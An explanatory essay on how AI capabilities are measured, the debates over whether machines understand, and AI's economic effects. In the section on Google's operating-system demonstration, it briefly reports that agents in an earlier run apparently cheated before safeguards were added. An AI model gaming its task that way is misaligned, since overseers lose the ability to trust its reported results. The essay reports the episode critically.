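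Some of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. The exam was also built only from starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so it overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy questions. It is better evidence about where they fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less there than on text. An employer could sensibly trust a model to summarise a contract but not to count the boxes in a photograph of a warehouse.

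### Longer pieces of work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to a real job. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

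The index measures the ability to do freelance work better than any exam does, and the steep rise in scores over thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that models improve only at tests. The best model still fell short on most projects. The index also leaves out jobs that need repeated discussion with the client, which are a large part of many freelancers' work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve puts its success rate at half. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and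 colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can be left alone for 27 hours, as people often assume. Horizons are also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. The horizons are imprecise too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons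 by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones. A computer scored them all, none involved working with other agents, and few penalised a single mistake or required the model to use resources sparingly.

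OpenAI's own figures support part of his criticism. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, agents reach 50% success at lengths of up to 27 hours, but at OpenAI agents fell below 50% on tasks of a few hours. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and OpenAI's staff choose what to hand over. But the same report undermines Witkin's stronger claim. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, so performance on real work was also improving quickly.

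### An operating system for $916

Benchmarks cannot easily cover projects that take days, so companies increasingly demonstrate their agents on a single large project. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, treat such trials as a distinct evaluation method. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents using its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built an entire operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt at a cost of $916.92.

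Stephan Rabanser of Princeton University and four colleagues examined the announcement in a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They checked whether Google's published account supported its claim, but did not repeat the experiment. They considered "single prompt" misleading because the prompt was many thousands of lines long, which Google disclosed halfway through its account. Google did not say how many attempts it took to write the prompt.

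Google also said the final run needed no further human guidance, but it didn't define guidance. It described tools for killing and restarting stuck agents, and an earlier run in which the agents seemed to cheat, after which the team added safeguards and started again. The $916 therefore seems to cover only the run that worked, not the earlier runs or the engineers' time.

Another concern was that the agents might have copied an existing system. Building a toy operating system is a common exercise for computer science students, and many finished versions are on the web. Google acknowledged this possibility but did not report comparing the agents' code with existing code. It also did not release the code, the prompt or the logs, so nobody outside the company could make the comparison.

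Rabanser and his colleagues credited Google with disclosing the cost, which many companies don't do. They also accepted the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They report no reply from Google to their criticisms. Their check shows that the public evidence supports a more modest claim: after considerable preparation, agents produced a kind of program that already existed in many versions, and the final run was cheap. The check does not show that the operating system was a fake or a copy.

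Companies still make such claims. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports that in an Anthropic demonstration, more than 1,000 agents using Fable 5.2 produced a working operating system in eight days. Before drawing conclusions from the demonstration, a buyer should ask the same questions about preparation, restarts and copied code.

### Agents that wrote research papers

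Several of the same researchers run CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, realistic tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the project's first experiment, in which an agent successfully developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Kirgis and colleagues report a later experiment that tested whether agents could do original AI research.

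The team found two groups of researchers who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agents received only each paper's main research question, and because the papers were not public, they could not look up or remember the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing credits. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

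Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. This surprised most of the collaborators the team had polled beforehand. The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' ideas, but they dropped ideas after small, weak experiments and didn't return to them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget and exceeded the conference's page limit.

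The agents also handled criticism badly. They had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more cautious but no more interesting.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objected that the test measured both the model and the software around it, which governs how an agent plans and keeps track of time. The team had anticipated a similar objection and repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but otherwise failed in many of the same ways. The paper includes no reply from Anthropic or OpenAI. Its findings are at least compatible with OpenAI's November report, in which the company wrote that people remain a core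 part of its research.

The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. Several of the study's authors acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and they released most of their records so that others could check their interpretation. A more serious problem is that the experiment had no human comparison. The original authors worked for months, and nobody knows whether a good researcher starting from nothing could have written an acceptable paper in six days. The experiment is good evidence that those agents could not do this work in mid-2026, but it covered only two papers and newer models have already overtaken the ones it tested, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do in December.

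### Whether the gap is widening

Kapoor and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is widening. A plausible cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour highly rated answers. It works well when a computer can check at once which attempts succeeded, as in coding and mathematics, but is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research topic.

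METR's November results support a gap between test scores and performance at work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a separate METR review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but warned that a measure of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

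The claim that the gap is widening is stronger, because it requires at least two measurements of open-ended work at different times. CRUX has so far published only one round of research papers. The evidence over time mostly shows improvement in both checkable and open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, and scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. Checkable work could still be improving faster, but nobody has measured both kinds on a common scale, and task lengths in hours can't be compared with percentages of projects.

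Naam found that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to infer workplace performance from METR's graph, although a few months of data from one company cannot establish a trend.

AI agents don't always do better on tasks whose results are easier to check. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though engineers can test whether such code works.

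The gap might also close if AI learned to judge open-ended work reliably, since its judgments could then provide the missing training signal. The AI reviewers in the CRUX experiment almost always rejected the agents' drafts, and the experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would mix AI-written papers with good unpublished ones to see whether the reviewers could tell them apart.

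## Whether machines understand, and what follows if they do not

Many critics accept that AI can score well on tests but deny that it understands anything. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "understand", a word people use in at least three senses.

In the weakest sense of "understand", a system understands a rule if it can explain the rule in other words and apply it to new cases. A stronger sense requires grasping meaning, which means connecting words to the things they are about, so that a system could pick out a coconut as well as write about one. The strongest sense is conscious comprehension, the experience of something making sense, as when a person suddenly gets a joke. Tests can largely settle whether a system understands in the first sense. They give weaker evidence about whether it grasps meaning, and there is no agreed test for conscious comprehension. Even people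 can understand something in one sense but not another. For example, someone blind from birth can use colour words well without ever having seen red.

People arguing about AI often switch between these senses and draw conclusions that don't follow. An advocate concludes that a model comprehends a problem because it solved it. A critic argues that a program has no experiences and so will fail on harder problems. Researchers blur the senses too. LaCroix and colleagues point out that the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, left open whether the model was reasoning. The paper's title nevertheless states that the method elicits reasoning.

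### Dreyfus on skill

The 1955 proposal that gave AI its name included a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender notes that calling this a conjecture spared its authors from having to support it. Hubert Dreyfus spent much of his career arguing that the conjecture was false.

Dreyfus observed that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver sees that the car ahead is about to pull out without working through a checklist. Dreyfus argued that this ability depends on having a body, on habit, and on a background sense of what matters in the situation. Nobody can write all of this down as facts and rules, because knowing when a rule applies takes more of the same background. He took a computer program to consist of facts and rules, so he concluded that no program could have this skill.

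How experts work and what programs consist of are empirical questions, but the claim that know-how cannot be written down is mainly conceptual. The best reply to Dreyfus accepts that claim but denies that programs need written rules. A neural network adjusts its numbers to fit examples, so it can pick up regularities that nobody has stated. It still follows rules of arithmetic, but Dreyfus had in mind rules about driving.

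Dreyfus's argument has held up well against the programs of his own day, but much less well against machines in general. Researchers who tried to write down rules for vision and everyday language made little progress, while programs that learned from examples succeeded. Even if Dreyfus was right about how people play chess, a machine could win by another method. The program Mac Hack beat him in the 1960s, and its successors beat the best human players, by searching enormous numbers of positions rather than by sensing which moves matter.

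### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a different argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with rule books. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes out answers a native speaker would accept. Searle argued that this person runs a program without understanding Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

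Searle grants that a rule book could produce such answers, though that is an empirical question. The other premises are conceptual. Opponents usually reply that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese though no single neuron in her brain does. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the books and leave the room, and would then be the whole system but still understand no Chinese. His opponents can respond that anyone who had memorised so much would have abilities she could not report on in English, so her denial that she understands Chinese is weak evidence. Neither side can prove its case, because they disagree about what sort of thing can understand.

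The argument already allows for perfect performance, so no exam result or theorem can count against it. For the same reason, it gives no grounds to expect a machine to fail at anything.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made an argument that does predict failure. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. To understand is to recover that intent. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only on form. Since form alone does not contain the link to anything outside language, they conclude that such a model cannot learn meaning.

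In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, but it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with a stock compliment. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

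The dispute started on social media in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave it a slogan when they called language models "stochastic parrots", because in their view the models string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

The definition of meaning is a conceptual premise, but how much a learner can recover from form is at least partly an empirical question, and here the argument is weaker. Bender and Koller contend that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly find new things to talk about. But a learner could instead build a model of whatever the messages describe. Kenneth Li and colleagues found something like this in 2022, when they trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board or the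 rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

That result is hard to reconcile with the parrot slogan. It counts less against Bender and Koller's definition, because a list of moves determines the whole state of an Othello board, whereas English text does not determine the state of the world. They could also argue that an internal map of the board is still not a link to real pieces on a table.

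Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly, but developers train them on more than form, including images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller explicitly exclude such cases from their argument. They argue that a model trained only on the text of Java programs could not learn to execute them, but concede that published code includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner might learn from these what the code means. So their argument, however strong it is against GPT-2, does not show that the models of 2026 don't understand meaning.

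They also wrote that if a system trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately between them, this would seem to contradict their thesis, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of the thesis could say that any new success doesn't require understanding either, but then the claim that a system does not understand would no longer predict anything about what it can do.

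### Larson on guessing at explanations

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson relies on a distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what follows from known facts, and induction generalises from many cases. Abduction, a term he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is a guess at what would explain something surprising, as when a plumber sees a damp patch on a dry day and suspects a cracked pipe.

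Larson argues that common sense and science both depend on abduction, that existing AI performs only deduction and induction, and that abduction cannot be reduced to either. He adds that nobody knows how to program abduction, and concludes that existing methods do not lead to general intelligence. His claim that abduction is irreducible is conceptual, while his claims about what existing systems do and what anyone knows how to program are empirical.

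The argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how developers trained it. Natural selection only preserves whatever reproduces, yet it produced people who form hypotheses, such as Peirce. A training method that only rewards good predictions might likewise produce a system that forms hypotheses.

### Two mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides a good test of Larson's claim, because a new proof or counterexample cannot be a mere summary of what people already believed.

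In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, so the extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Its proof, which nine mathematicians simplified and checked, shows that for some fixed ε above zero there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how the proof works in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

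The construction begins with a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space where each point has many coordinates and each coordinate is a position in a plane. Some steps between lattice points have length exactly one in every coordinate. Keeping the same single coordinate of every lattice point in a bounded region turns each such step within the region into a pair of points in the plane one unit apart. Erdős's grid corresponds to the simplest number system that works this way. The new part of the model's construction is its use of an infinite sequence of more complicated number systems, in which these steps become numerous enough to beat his bound.

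The simplified proof gives an ε of only about 6 × 10^-38, which Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised to 0.014. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, notes that the best known upper limit is still n^(4/3), so the true growth rate remains unknown.

The model's written reasoning includes what looks very much like a hypothesis, that some arrangements of points might need enormously complicated algebra to describe and that this might be a source of counterexamples. It also includes the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look." Alon and colleagues think most experts probably believed the conjecture, so the model was not repeating the consensus. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run with a different model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no internet access and arrived at the same central design after 15 rounds of exploration.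 That run is less impressive than the original because the people who started it knew that a counterexample existed.

The model's ingredients were decades old, and mathematicians had already used similar towers of number systems in coding theory. A defender of Larson could object on these grounds, but most human discoveries also combine old ingredients. A better objection is that guessing where to find a counterexample is not quite the same as explaining a surprising fact, and that a proof quickly shows whether the guess was right. A doctor facing an unfamiliar illness has no such check. The agents that attempted AI research for Kirgis and colleagues had reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. So the claim that machines cannot form new hypotheses now looks untenable, but how well they do it outside mathematics is less certain.

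The other result concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map that never merges nearby points never merges distant ones either, so another polynomial map can reverse it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual social media post in July 2026. He had found it with the company's Fable 5 model.

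The map passes the local test everywhere in three-dimensional space, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. A student can check this in a few minutes, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao judges it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map, in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). For a map to pass the local test, 1,329 coefficients must all cancel, but a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The two-dimensional case is still open.

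Unlike the unit distance proof, the formula came without an explanation of why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain about this in *Jacobian Conjecture*, and they could account for the terms in the formula but not for their coefficients. Tao explains more, deriving essentially the same map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same point. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, and he still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

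People therefore knew that the answer was right before they understood why. The formula is excellent evidence of successful use, but it does not settle whether the model had anything like Tao's explanation. Neither result bears on consciousness.

### Apple's puzzles

Critics have also tried to find the limits of AI reasoning by experiment. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

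Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the solution procedure made no real difference. Apple's team concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises.

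In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in Apple's tests. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had marked models as failing when they did not solve these impossible cases. Lawsen also reported that models sometimes cut long answers short deliberately. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, though he admitted that he had run too few trials to draw strong statistical conclusions.

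Apple's revised version drops the impossible crossings and stacks of more than 12 disks, but defends the main finding. Models already failed at crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. With ten disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves, long before the model ran out of space. This is a good answer to Lawsen, who estimated that the models had room for 12 or 13 disks.

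Later experiments supported parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled once there were about eight disks. Yet it easily solved river crossings with 100 pairs when the boat held four. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think models fail because tiny errors in picking out the relevant symbols accumulate until the model writes a wrong one, rather than because reasoning collapses. Their formula, with only two adjustable numbers, fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case.

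Error correction helps, as it should if accumulated error is the problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small, cheap model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system requested one move at a time, discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, and repeated each request until one answer led by three votes. The researchers had put the strategy in the prompt, so the result shows reliable execution rather than discovery. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that leading models still collapsed on long problems when working unaided, but did much better when they could write and run code.

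The finding that still holds is that these models make mistakes in long, exact procedures when they have no tools. That matters to anyone planning to use them this way, but it is a poor reason to call their thinking an illusion. A person dictating 1,023 moves from memory would probably make mistakes too, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to an exam that requires students to integrate by hand, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model can do alone. But they also invoke the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools effectively without real comprehension. This changes the subject, because their experiment measured whether models solved puzzles, not whether they comprehended them. By Searle's standard, a model that solved every puzzle without tools would lack comprehension too.

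### Whether "AI" names one thing

Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The topics proposed for the 1956 workshop included programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. In her account, John McCarthy needed a label to group these topics for a funder and distance them from the rival field of cybernetics. Today the label covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend products, transcribe speech and generate text. She regards these as separate systems built for different purposes, and thinks grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly.

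If she is right, the question "Does AI understand?" has no answer until someone specifies the system and the sense of "understand." Critics need to be just as specific. Dreyfus's objections to programs made of explicit rules do not automatically apply to neural networks, and an argument about models trained only on text does not cover models that also learn from images.

Her description of the systems as purpose-built has become less accurate, since a single language model can now translate, write software and do research mathematics. She is still right to warn against treating a huge dataset or a variety of tasks as proof of generality, but the variety needs some explanation. A loose term can still be useful. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and insulin, and people manage well enough by asking whether a particular medicine works for a particular illness.

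### Understanding, performance and responsibility

A machine can perform well without understanding what it does. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet it almost never gets a sum wrong. If Searle was right, a machine could also diagnose illness better than any doctor without understanding anything. Critics who expect a system to fail therefore need evidence about its errors, such as the Michigan study of the sepsis alarm. Doubts about understanding can help them decide where to look for errors, particularly in situations unlike anything in the training data, but they still have to check whether the errors occur.

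Good performance does not imply fitness to bear responsibility. A gifted twelve-year-old may understand a contract better than her parents do, but courts will generally not hold her to it. Responsibility depends partly on being answerable for one's actions, which no test score measures. Weizenbaum also doubted machines' fitness because he thought their intelligence would be alien to human concerns. If a hospital proves that its program diagnoses better than its doctors, it has a strong reason to consult the program, but it still has to decide who will answer to the patient when a diagnosis is wrong.

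## From capability to social effect

A hospital may have a program that diagnoses better than its doctors and still get little from it. Somebody has to build the program into the software doctors use, the doctors have to consult it, and the hospital may need to change its appointments, training and insurance. So how soon AI transforms society depends on how quickly these steps happen as well as on how good the models are.

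### From invention to reorganised work

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan separate the steps from capability to social effect. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models, that let AI do more. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy, including the changes organisations make to benefit from it. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's spread to most law firms is diffusion. A firm that charges by the hour may then have to change its prices, because the tool leaves it with fewer hours to bill.

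The usual historical comparison is the electric factory. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee, citing the economist Paul David. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work.

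Something similar happens within a single job. aleximas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings. Suppose she spends 30% of her week writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The same work now takes 70% + 3% = 73% of a week, so she gets about 1.37 times as much done. Even if writing code took no time, she would get at most about 1.43 times as much done unless the other 70% of her job also changed.

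### The normal technology thesis

Kapoor and Narayanan use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which were transformative but remained tools. They argue against the picture of AI as a separate species that will decide its own future. Their premises are that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, rather than develops it, and that deployment can go only as fast as people and organisations change their habits and rules. They conclude that large economic and social effects will take decades even if capability improves quickly, and that institutions will have many chances to shape those effects.

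In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that slow adoption delays better products, because AI now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. He also cites a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, acknowledge that many readers find the core of their thesis almost tautological. That is fair for the first premise, since people must use a model before anyone benefits from it. Their forecast that AI's effects on society will take decades is much bolder, and it relies heavily on comparisons with older technologies. Electrification required wiring and new buildings, whereas an office can try a chatbot in an afternoon. They answer that having access to a product is different from reorganising work around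 it. The figures on work hours support them but date from August 2024, before agents were in wide use.

In their November 2026 restatement, Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI capability is progressing rapidly. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's social effects, but they put more weight on speeding that change up. Their example is medicine. Advocates expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptics should also ask whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe. The 2025 essay argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions, while the restatement calls for "dramatic institutional change" to adapt to it. These claims are compatible,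 but the second makes AI sound considerably less like a normal technology.

### Acemoglu's estimate, reworked

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of what AI will add to productivity. In 2024, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The result is the increase in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

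He assumed that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and expected it to be worth using in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

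Later evidence gives reasons to raise both inputs. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, and language models have since become far more capable. Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations with Claude in November 2025 and estimated that Claude cut the time for a task by 80%. The results below come from putting that saving into Acemoglu's formula and, separately, from assuming that AI is worth using for every exposed task.

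| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI is worth using in every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI saves 80% of labour cost, not 27% | 4.6% | 43% | 2.0% |
| Both changes | 20% | 43% | 8.6% |

The last two rows are rough because the multiplication is accurate only for small savings. But the table shows that a thirteenfold disagreement about the effect of AI can come from two inputs that no one can measure well yet.

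Anthropic did its own version of the calculation with a broader set of tasks and estimated gains of 1.1% a year in total factor productivity and 1.8% a year in labour productivity (output per hour of work). These numbers are weak grounds for planning because Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the analysis could not include the time people spent checking or fixing its answers afterwards. It also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years, which is the point in dispute. The Decoder reported that Anthropic later cut the 1.8% by about half to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. *AI Economics* (2026) gives an adjusted range of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year, which also allows for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. Even the bottom of that range implies a gain at least six times Acemoglu's.

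Acemoglu readily admitted that he was hugely uncertain, according to Fortune (2024). He thought models might make tremendous progress and do far more than his 4.6%, or might transform science, but he considered both unlikely. Models have since made that progress, so his estimate is no longer a reasonable forecast of what AI could do. It could still be close to what AI does by 2034 if organisations adopt AI slowly enough.

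### Developers who felt faster

Estimates like these depend on how much time AI saves, and people are poor judges of that. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

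The trial is good evidence about a narrow case. These developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been slight. The gap between the developers' perceived and actual speed has aged better.

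METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part at all, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit.

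In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's disclosure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He infers that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree. The inference depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a machine writes most of it.

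### Profits and national productivity

An MIT study from July 2025 found that 95% of organisations saw no measurable positive return on their investment in AI after six months, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. AI may still have helped them. Six months is a short time to reorganise work, competition may have forced some organisations to pass their savings on to customers, and some of the benefit may have gone to staff through easier work. But the finding is hard to reconcile with claims that AI had already transformed business by then.

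Later surveys suggest that most firms have adopted AI but do not use it much. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 found that 69% of firms used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but more than 80% of the executives reported no change in sales per employee over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also describes adoption among American firms as widespread but shallow, with measured gains smaller than executives perceive.

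American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) doubts that AI alone started this acceleration, because the acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far, though they expect it to become large. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that this explains little of the national increase.

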